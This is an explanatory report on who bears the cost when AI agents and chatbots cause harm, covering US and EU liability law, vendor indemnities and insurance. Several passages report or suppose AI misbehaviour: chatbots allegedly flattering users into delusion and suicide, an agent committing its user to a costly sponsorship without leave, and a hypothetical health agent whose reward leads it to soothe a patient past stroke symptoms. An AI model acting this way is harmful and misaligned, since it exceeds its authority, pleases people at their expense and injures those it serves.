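A US court can refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable. Judges generally look for both an unfair process, such as surprising terms that the buyer had no chance to negotiate, and unreasonably one-sided terms. Businesses seldom win with this argument because courts expect them to read their contracts. A well-known exception is *A&M Produce v. FMC*, a 1982 California appeals court case in which a farming company had bought a tomato-sorting machine that could not handle its crop. The court refused to enforce both the seller's disclaimer and its exclusion of consequential losses, partly because a buyer would hardly expect to buy such equipment without any enforceable standard of performance.

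The wholesaler could make a similar argument about an agent that cannot do its job, and California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. But the wholesaler might struggle to show surprise, since every vendor warns that output may be wrong. Anthropic also sends disputes to private arbitration, where decisions don't bind later tribunals and often stay confidential, so one customer's success would do little to help the next.

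The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 gives consumers some help. It doesn't require sellers to offer a warranty, but a seller who gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied ones. If the written warranty is "limited", the seller may restrict how long the implied ones last. Awkwardly, this lets a company keep its disclaimer of implied warranties by giving no written warranty, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their consumer terms.

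The Act also covers only tangible property normally used for personal or household purposes. It would apply to a robot vacuum cleaner with an AI model, but probably not to a chatbot subscription. Some states go further and forbid sellers from disclaiming implied warranties on consumer goods. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge in their terms that parts of their disclaimers may not apply everywhere. The next section covers the kinds of liability that no disclaimer can remove.

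### Does a disclaimer mean the product is bad?

A disclaimer can be read as an admission. Like the seller of an empty box in Grossman's apple example, a vendor that refuses to promise accuracy might know that its model is inaccurate. Anthropic and OpenAI partly confirm this. Anthropic describes AI models as still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety, and OpenAI attributes errors to the probabilistic nature of machine learning.

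The opposing view is that disclaimers are ordinary software practice, so buyers learn nothing about quality from them. Economists call it pooling when good and bad sellers all do the same thing. Suppose seven in ten vendors have good agents and all ten sell "as is". A buyer who reads a disclaimer still faces a 70% chance that the agent is good. Disclaimers become informative only once some good vendors stop using them. If a fifth of the good vendors offered a real warranty instead and no bad vendor did, the chance that a vendor with a disclaimer was good would fall to about 65%.

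A good AI vendor could prefer to disclaim warranties along with everyone else, although Grossman's argument predicts that the best vendor would be the first to stop. The vendor may not know its own system's failure rate, and the loss from a failure depends partly on what the customer lets the agent do. The first vendor to offer a generous warranty might also attract the customers with the riskiest plans.

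The pooling argument is stronger for a buyer choosing between vendors. Any doubts the vendors have seem to concern the technology as a whole, so the buyer can't use them to rank the products. The small differences between contracts don't help much either. OpenAI and SpaceXSI warrant that their business services match the documentation and Anthropic doesn't, but that promise carries so little risk that a vendor with a poor model could make it too.

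A disclaimer can be more informative when a vendor applies it to only some of its products. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which are still in testing, and cautions that they may be less reliable than its finished ones. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also exclude them from its indemnities. Here the company's promises do vary with its own view of the product. Promises also vary by type of loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both agree to defend business customers against certain intellectual-property claims, and both exempt that duty from the liability cap. The vendors thus accept some large risks, but not the risk of wrong output.

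### What a large customer can change

Big customers often negotiate their own contracts, but few of these become public. One that did is the version of OpenAI's business agreement that the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026. It differs from the May 2025 standard agreement in several ways:

- The customer no longer has to indemnify OpenAI.
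- Disputes follow the federal Contract Disputes Act instead of going to private arbitration.
- If OpenAI discontinues a service, the customer gets a refund of the unused fees.
- The cap no longer applies to fraud, or to death or injury that OpenAI causes by negligence.

OpenAI still warrants only that the service will match its documentation, and otherwise sells it "as is". The twelve-month cap still applies to ordinary business losses, and the agency remains solely responsible for judging whether output is accurate.

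This is weak evidence of what bargaining can achieve, because federal law accounts for some of the changes. For example, government agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities. An agency might also obtain better terms in its order form, which covers an individual purchase and overrides the general agreement if the two conflict. A private customer that won a real performance guarantee could also put it in the order form, where other buyers would not see it.

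## Liability that a contract cannot remove

A disclaimer binds only people who have agreed to it. The shopkeeper whose website crashed under the agent's requests never saw the vendor's terms, and most consumers who accept such terms don't read them. Reading them would hardly help, because the leading vendors all sell "as is". Legislatures and courts therefore impose a guarantee for some kinds of harm, even when the seller has refused to give one.

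A guarantee that every vendor must give doesn't help buyers tell good vendors from bad ones, but it still costs the bad ones more. With the earlier example's failure rates of 2% and 20%, compulsory full cover for a loss of 100 would cost a good vendor 2 per sale and a bad one 20, so a bad vendor would improve its agent to match the good one's if that cost less than 18 per sale. But careful customers pay for this cover too, and some may stop buying, as the harmless buyers did in Hay and Spier's example.

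### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution. Any injured person can claim, including a bystander who never dealt with the manufacturer. No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, and national law cannot cap it.

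The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old law applied to those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the directive's date to 8 December.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product. According to the preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or over the internet. US sales law, by contrast, leaves the status of hosted AI open. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds an AI model supplied this way into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

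The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so the status of a chatbot's answers is less clear. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. The preamble supports this reply because it holds manufacturers liable for their products' hazardous behaviour.

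### What counts as a defect, and who pays

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice could be defective even if every answer came with a notice to check it.

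Under the preamble to the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. This exception matters for hosted AI because the developer can change the model at any time.

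Suppose a German toy company builds a talking doll on an American developer's model, and the doll persuades a child to swallow a battery. If the model was defective and made the doll defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company. If the developer has no presence in the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative there. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then sells it. This could include a company that retrains a general model to give medical advice.

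### Proving a claim

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose it. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

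The court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

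The court must also presume the causal link if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. It must do the same if the claimant has established a defect that typically causes that kind of damage. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and states that claimants need not explain how an AI system works.

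These rules could greatly increase what a vendor expects to pay. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an injury worth €5 million. If the new rules raised the share of claims that victims could prove from one in ten to six in ten, the vendor's expected cost would rise from €5,000 to €30,000.

A claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, even if the change results from an AI system's continued learning.

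### The losses it leaves out

| Loss | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | A care robot drops a patient | Yes |
| Damage to property with some private use | A home agent overheats a boiler and floods the kitchen | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | The same agent floods a workshop | No |
| Loss of data with no professional use | A coding agent deletes family photographs | Yes |
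| Loss of data with any professional use | It deletes a freelancer's client files | No |
| Damage to the product itself | The care robot breaks its own arm | No |
| Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination | An agent makes a bad purchase | Not by itself |

Financial losses, such as lost wages, count if they follow from damage that the directive covers, such as an injury. The wholesaler could not recover any of its $20 million loss under the directive, which covers only damage suffered by natural persons. The shopkeeper is a natural person but could not recover lost sales alone, because they are a purely financial loss. Both would have to rely on contracts or other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

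The same gap can affect private individuals, as a case in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) shows. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Even if a court found the agent defective, the directive would not entitle him to compensation, because his loss was purely financial.

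The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims. It covered claims based on fault, which can include claims for a company's financial losses where national law allows. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Claimants outside the product liability directive must therefore rely on ordinary national rules of proof.

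### Different rules in different countries

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert written less than four months before the deadline, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

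Delays matter because a private claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite that law. Someone injured by an AI system in Spain could therefore have a weaker claim than someone injured by the same system in Hungary.

Liability also depends on the release date. A chatbot that went on the market in November 2026 remains under the 1985 law, which does not mention software. The chatbot comes under the new law only if a later update substantially modifies it.

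### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Claimants can sue in negligence or in strict liability, which in product cases requires a defect in the product. A disclaimer generally can't defeat a claim for personal injury. But most states apply some version of the economic loss rule, which stops buyers from using product liability to recover purely financial losses, so the wholesaler would again have to rely mainly on its contract. It might have a claim for spoiled stock if the agent turned off a freezer, because US law can cover physical damage to a company's property other than the product itself.

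Strict liability applies only to products. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the definition in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law: "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Software is not tangible, but the *Restatement* also accepts other things as products, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way. A court could therefore treat chatbots as products without abandoning the definition.

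The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated it as one because the claims concerned its design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question remained open. Either way, the ruling resolves little, because the judge considered only whether the mother's allegations could support a claim, and the parties settled before the court tested them.

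OpenAI faces similar claims. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to National Law Review, the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, partly because OpenAI designed it to please its users. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one such suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the claimants argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

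Neither the coordination order nor a federal ruling of April 2026 decides who is right. The ruling, in a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, only allowed the suit to continue alongside a separate one in state court, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) explains. OpenAI was still contesting liability that October, when it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

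A social media case is somewhat encouraging for the claimants. A California jury had held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta said it expected to win on appeal. The companies had relied on the constitutional right to free speech and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished the platforms' design from the content on them. This distinction may be harder to draw for a chatbot, because its design shows mainly in what it writes.

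Claimants who can't prove a defect may also be unable to succeed in a negligence claim. In 2026 California's Supreme Court heard a claim that the drug company Gilead had delayed a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the court rejected the claim and expressed "significant doubts" that a manufacturer can be negligent over a product with no defect. An AI developer could cite this ruling against a claim that it should have released a safer model sooner. If a court treated a chatbot as a service, however, ordinary negligence law could still require the developer to take reasonable care.

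### Bills that would change the answer

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would classify chatbots as products, apply strict liability and make providers responsible for ensuring that their chatbots don't injure users. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) points out that the bill could also apply to businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website. In November the bill was still in committee.

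Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move federal law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, if the developers publish certain technical information. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

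California has already enacted a narrower rule, AB 316. As Yao explains, the law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

### A wrong objective that has not yet hurt anyone

A product can be defective under the European directive before it has injured anyone, because the test is how safe it is. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that every pacemaker in a group with an unusually high risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in that particular one. The directive's preamble now applies this idea to any product from the same series as one already proven defective. The reasoning fits AI well because copies of a model are more alike than pacemakers are, so claimants who proved that one copy had a dangerous objective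 would hardly need to examine the others.

A defect alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, though. The pacemaker patients needed surgery to replace their devices, and the court accepted the cost of a necessary operation as damage from personal injury. Replacing a misaligned AI system causes only financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. US product liability also normally requires an injury or property damage.

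Courts can sometimes act earlier by ordering someone to prevent a specific harm. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes an April 2026 case in which a woman said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge kept his account blocked. She could name the person she feared and explain what he might do, but someone worried about a model's hidden objective might not be able to give a court either kind of detail.

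After an injury, a claimant may not need to prove the system's training objective. Suppose a vendor trains a health agent by rewarding it when patients report feeling well. The agent learns to talk patients out of worrying, and one of them ignores the symptoms of a stroke. The family could show the court the conversation and argue that no safe health product would give such advice. Yao recommends relying on such records because methods for reading a neural network's internal workings are not reliable enough for a court.

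Product liability can thus give a vendor some reason to look for wrong objectives, but only to the extent that they might cause provable injuries. The wholesaler's agent, which sought discounts from inflated list prices, had the wrong objective from the start, but it caused only financial loss and no such injury.

### The defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's directive gives manufacturers what lawyers call the development-risk defence. A manufacturer isn't liable for an injury if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't escape liability by failing to look. But if no known method could have revealed the health agent's objective, the vendor appears to have a good argument.

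Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have found this objective in this model, but developers have known for years that training can produce objectives they did not intend. An English court faced a similar problem in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*, a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood was infected but had no test to identify it. Applying the 1985 law, the judge ruled that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the infection in a given bag.

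By that reasoning, the health agent's vendor would be liable. The vendor could reply that infected blood was a known hazard with a known effect, whereas "the model may have some wrong objective" is too vague to count as knowledge of a defect. This reply is weaker if researchers had already seen similar training produce similar behaviour, and stronger if nobody had described that kind of objective. The preamble's statement that manufacturers should be responsible for unexpected behaviour also counts against the vendor, but it concerns whether a product is defective, not whether this defence applies.

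The defence also depends on what was known when the product was released or while it was under the manufacturer's control. Suppose the vendor released its agent in January 2027, researchers published a way to detect such objectives that November, and the agent harmed the patient in March 2028. If the vendor could still update the agent, the family could argue that the defect had become discoverable before the injury. This argument would fail if researchers published the method only in 2029.

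The defence could discourage research on detecting wrong objectives, because the companies that might invoke it do much of that research and each new method makes the defence harder to use. A single developer would gain little by stopping if others continued, but the defence would remain available for longer if the whole industry neglected the research.

Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Someone harmed by an AI system's hidden objective could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

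US law has no single equivalent, but many states reach a similar result through their definition of a defect, which depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some scholars whom Yao discusses argue that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if no one can predict a particular failure. That argument might satisfy the foreseeability requirement, but the patient's family would still need an expert to explain how the vendor could have trained a safer agent. If no one in the field knows how to prevent that kind of objective, the claim could fail in those states.

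## Which losses vendors agree to bear for customers

Product liability law mostly leaves the wholesaler's financial losses to its contract with the vendor, which caps or excludes nearly all of them. But AI vendors do accept one large risk for their business customers. If someone sues a customer for infringing copyright or other intellectual property, the vendor will often defend the case and pay the damages.

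Suppose the wholesaler uses an OpenAI model to generate a picture of oranges for its catalogue. A photographer recognises a near copy of her own picture and sues the wholesaler. Under OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025, the indemnity works as follows:

1. The wholesaler promptly tells OpenAI about the claim in writing.
2. OpenAI takes over the defence and chooses the lawyers. The wholesaler must cooperate, and may hire its own lawyer at its own expense.
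3. OpenAI decides whether to settle. It needs the wholesaler's consent unless the settlement leaves the wholesaler with nothing to pay or admit and takes away none of its rights.
4. If the photographer wins or settles, OpenAI pays her.

Anthropic follows a similar procedure. Late notice releases it from its duty only if the delay materially harmed the defence. Its customers can refuse a settlement that would make them admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation, but not unreasonably.

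If the defence costs $300,000, the photographer receives $60,000 and the wholesaler spends $40,000 reprinting its catalogue, OpenAI bears $360,000. The wholesaler bears the other $40,000 because the indemnity covers third-party claims, not the customer's own losses. The defence is the more valuable part here, since the wholesaler might have had to pay its lawyers even if it won.

If OpenAI expects an infringement claim against one of its services, it may also buy a licence or change the service. If neither is feasible, it may end the contract and refund the unused fees. Ending the contract would protect the wholesaler from further claims but leave it without its agent.

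### What the indemnities cover

Microsoft and Google announced indemnities for AI output in 2023. Google Cloud says it provides two, one for claims about the data Google used to train its models and one for claims about what the models generate. According to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, Google said the training-data indemnity was not new. Business customers receive both indemnities automatically.

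Google's general cloud terms, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, exempt these indemnities from the usual cap on damages. State of AI, an unsigned online comparison of five vendors' contracts, including Microsoft's, reports that every cap exempts indemnities.

| Vendor | Claims covered | Main conditions | Cap | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Intellectual-property claims over output | Required safeguards in place, where customers can configure them | No | Free products; trademark claims |
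| Google | Claims over training data and output | No intentional infringement; filters left on | No | Preview versions of models |
| OpenAI | Claims that the service or its output infringes | Safety features left on; output unmodified; no infringement the customer should have noticed | No | Consumers; beta services; synthetic voices made from text prompts; trademark claims |
| Anthropic | Claims over training data, paid use and output | Use within the contract; no infringement the customer should have noticed | No | Consumers; trademark claims; patented inventions in output |

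Amazon and Adobe make similar promises for narrower sets of products. Amazon covers its own AI services, such as its Nova models, and advertises the cover as uncapped. Customers who use another company's model through Amazon's Bedrock platform must rely on that company's terms for any cover. Adobe covers images that business customers on eligible plans make with its Firefly generator, which it says it trained on licensed and public-domain material.

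The lists of covered products can be specific. Google Cloud (2026) covers only "generally available" versions of the Gemini models on its agent platform, so a customer testing an early version has no indemnity. OpenAI extends its indemnity for output to customers of its programming interface and its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but doesn't list ChatGPT Business, a plan for smaller companies, in that clause. Some vendors don't cover output at all. IPsoft, which sells AI assistants to businesses, warns that output may infringe other people's rights and excludes such claims from its indemnity.

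### How a customer can lose its cover

The wholesaler would probably crop the picture of the oranges and add a price before printing it. OpenAI's indemnity for output doesn't apply where "Output was modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products from elsewhere. Read literally, this removes the cover even though the crop had nothing to do with the copying. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's modification. A court might read OpenAI's exclusion in the same way, but the wholesaler would have to argue for that before it knew whether OpenAI would pay its legal costs.

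Other exclusions concern the customer's own conduct. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have to defend the wholesaler if it had uploaded the photographer's picture without permission and asked for something similar, or if it should have noticed that the result was a copy. These exclusions fit Priest's theory, because the customer is best placed to prevent such claims.

Conditions about safeguards address the double moral hazard that also affects warranties, since the vendor builds the filters and the customer can turn some of them off. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of services with configurable safety systems to use every mandatory safeguard in its documentation. These have included an instruction to the model not to infringe copyright, and tests whose results the customer must keep. Customers of Copilot products with fixed safety systems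 are exempt.

Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, which advises Microsoft's customers, expected few customers to meet the conditions and thought compliance would probably require extra services and staff training. This is a forecast, not a count of rejected claims, and it applies least to customers with fixed safety systems. But it shows how an uncapped promise can be worth little, because a customer that has lost its test results may get nothing.

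### Why copyright came first

Vendors had a commercial reason to start with copyright. Companies wanted to use generated text and images but feared lawsuits over them, and Microsoft cited those concerns as a reason for extending its promise of indemnity to more products. Corporate lawyers could block a purchase the rest of the company wanted. Vendors could address the lawyers' concerns by offering an indemnity, even though it didn't settle whether the models were legal.

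Copyright claims also suit a guarantee because a court can compare the claimant's work with the output, and the law defines the wrong and sets rules for damages. The customer doesn't have to prove infringement to use an indemnity, since a lawsuit alleging it is enough to trigger the vendor's duty to defend. A wrong order is much harder to assess, because the fault may lie with the agent, the wholesaler's instructions or a supplier's misleading price list.

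The vendor is also in the best position to reduce the risk. It chooses the training data, decides whether to license it and builds the filters that block near copies. It may already be defending itself in court on the same legal question, so it can defend a customer for less than the customer would spend starting from nothing.

The cost of the promise depends on how often claims arise. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 business customers and one of them each year faces a copyright suit costing $5 million. The indemnity then costs the vendor an average of $50 per customer and relieves each customer of a remote but frightening risk. Now suppose one wholesaler in a hundred loses $20 million each year through its agent's bad orders. Covering those losses would cost $200,000 per wholesaler, which is the whole annual fee. These figures are invented, but they show how a vendor can sensibly offer unlimited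 cover for one risk and almost none for another.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages could in theory have exceeded $72 billion.

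Anthropic's settlement with book authors shows how large copyright exposure can become, but it did not involve indemnities, because the authors sued Anthropic for its own conduct and none of its customers was a defendant. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books could be lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement released Anthropic only from claims about its past conduct, and not from claims that its models' output copies a book.

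A customer's main risk comes from output, because the customer publishes the picture or text. Claimants would normally bring claims about training against the developer, but they might also argue that a customer infringes by using a model built from pirated works. Anthropic and Google expressly cover such claims. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* also named training data. Its May 2025 agreement covers claims that "the Services infringe" without mentioning training data, so to be covered, a customer would have to argue that unlawful training makes the service itself infringing.

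Few claimants have tested these commitments. Insurance Journal (2023) observed that lawsuits over generative AI had generally targeted developers rather than individual users. Developers have more money, and one suit against a developer can cover millions of works. A Munich court gave claimants another reason to sue developers in November 2025, when it held OpenAI rather than its users responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests.

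There appears to be no public record of an AI vendor paying a judgment or settlement under one of these indemnities. Vendors may have settled some claims confidentially, and a good filter could have prevented others, so the lack of known payments is as hard to interpret as CrowdStrike's record on its security warranty.

Buyers also learn little from an indemnity about how the developer obtained its training data, because even a developer that copied much of the internet can offer one cheaply if hardly anyone sues customers. Adobe's description of its training data is more informative than its promise to pay, provided that someone can check the description.

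### What customers still have to pay for

The indemnities in the table cover intellectual-property claims. They don't cover most of the ways in which an agent is likely to hurt someone:

- **Wrong advice.** In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, which was untrue. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 in 2024. An airline with one of these indemnities would still have had to pay.
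- **Faulty code.** If a coding agent copies someone's program, the vendor may defend the customer. If the agent writes original code that deletes the customer's orders, the loss stays with the customer. So does a claim that the code uses a patented invention, under Anthropic's terms.
- **Discrimination.** An employer whose hiring tool rejects older applicants faces a claim under employment law.
- **Unauthorised acts.** If the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudulent invoice, nobody's intellectual property is involved.

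In September 2026, OpenAI added a clause on agents, which ConductAtlas recorded. The clause makes customers responsible for what agents do and share on their behalf, and for the transactions the agents make. Customers must also set limits, review the agents' actions and raise payment errors with their bank.

Customers also indemnify vendors. Suppose the wholesaler built its purchasing agent on OpenAI's models, and the shopkeeper whose site the agent crashed sues OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build. The cap on damages doesn't apply to this duty either. The wholesaler could therefore have to cover the whole loss, although for most losses of its own it could recover from OpenAI no more than it had paid in a year.

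Anthropic's version is narrower. Its business customers must defend it against claims related to the data they provide or to their breaches of its usage rules, also without a cap. Its consumers get no indemnity for output but must indemnify Anthropic if they break its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*. ConductAtlas also reports that in October 2026 Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents and changed its indemnification clause to include breaches involving them.

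These clauses can move a loss between the vendor and its customer, but they can't stop the shopkeeper from suing either of them. Anthropic acknowledged a related weakness in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, which it filed on 26 October. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic's warning that its contractual protections "may be insufficient". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company expects possible claims from customers and users over agents that go rogue. Anthropic told investors that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do.

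Anthropic doesn't treat its caps as certain to hold, but its warning isn't a forecast that courts will strike them down. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, as a finance professor told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and leaving one out can expose them to shareholder suits. Anthropic also said it is unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when those actions legally bind the company that deployed the agent. If a wholesaler's agent orders ten lorries of oranges by mistake, the wholesaler can't tell whether it has suffered a loss until it knows whether the order is binding.

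### Paying only for results

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge only when the agent succeeds. Intercom launched its agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 for each customer query it resolved. Sierra charges for agreed results, such as a resolved query or a customer persuaded not to cancel, and in most cases charges nothing if a person has to take over. Both arrangements make the vendor's income depend on how well the agent works, though neither is an indemnity.

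Suppose the wholesaler places 100,000 orders a year and pays $2 for each correct one. A vendor whose agent fails 2% of the time earns $196,000, while one whose agent fails 20% of the time earns $160,000. If failed orders go back to the wholesaler's staff at no extra cost, this pricing protects the wholesaler well, because the wholesaler pays only for work it can use.

When failures cause damage, the vendor's lost revenue can be much smaller than the customer's losses. If each failure costs the wholesaler $50, the worse agent causes $1 million of losses a year and the better one $100,000. The worse agent's vendor earns only $36,000 less, which is 4% of the $900,000 difference in losses. A full refund would be limited too, since it can't exceed what the customer paid. To cover the damage, a vendor has to promise more than its fee, and some vendors now do so with an insurer's backing.

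The losses a vendor bears also depend on how the contract defines success. Intercom has counted a query as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, but some customers leave because they have given up. Air Canada's passenger left wrongly believing that he could claim his discount later. Under a rule like Intercom's, the airline would have paid for that conversation as a success.

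## How insurance for AI failures works

A vendor that promises to pay for its agent's mistakes can insure itself against the cost. The wholesaler can then count on the insurer's money as well as the vendor's, which helps if the vendor is a start-up with few assets. A company that uses AI can also insure its own losses. Either kind of policy is called affirmative cover if it expressly includes losses caused by AI.

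Munich Re, a German company best known for insuring other insurers, issued its first AI policy in 2018, which covered a fraud-detection model. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* divides its current range, called aiSure, into three kinds of cover. The first pays what a vendor owes its customers under a performance guarantee. The second pays a company's own losses when a model it uses underperforms. The third covers lawsuits, such as a claim that a model discriminated against job applicants.

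### A guarantee with a threshold

The cover for vendors works roughly as follows, according to Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*:

1. The vendor and Munich Re choose a metric for one specified task, such as the share of orders an agent gets wrong.
2. Munich Re reviews how the vendor built and monitors the model. It also studies the model's past results and its performance on a test sample that represents the inputs it will meet in use.
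3. They agree on a threshold. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Emerj that this depends on how much the metric is likely to vary.
4. The vendor guarantees the threshold to its customers.
5. If the model performs worse than the threshold and customers lose money, Munich Re covers their losses.

A vendor might guarantee that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Other guarantees cover each result separately. Barker, whose AI values luxury goods used as loan collateral, pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. Munich Re's *aiSure* lists Barker among the vendors whose warranties the insurer backs. Carrier Management (2022) described a similar arrangement with TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries.

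The choice between a threshold and a guarantee for each result affects how much of the loss the buyer bears. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides for a conference of actuaries, described Munich Re's business as insuring "the risk of errors above expectation". Suppose the wholesaler's vendor guarantees that its agent will get no more than 3% of 100,000 orders wrong in a year, and each wrong order costs $50. If the agent gets 5% wrong, a policy that pays for the excess covers 2,000 orders, or $100,000, and the wholesaler bears the other $150,000.

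Now suppose the agent gets only 2% of orders wrong, but one of those orders costs $20 million. The guarantee pays nothing, because the agent has met its target. Munich Re says its AI insurance suits "high frequency, low severity events", and a guarantee that pays only when the average error rate passes a threshold is suited to such events. A customer worried about a single ruinous mistake needs cover with a different trigger.

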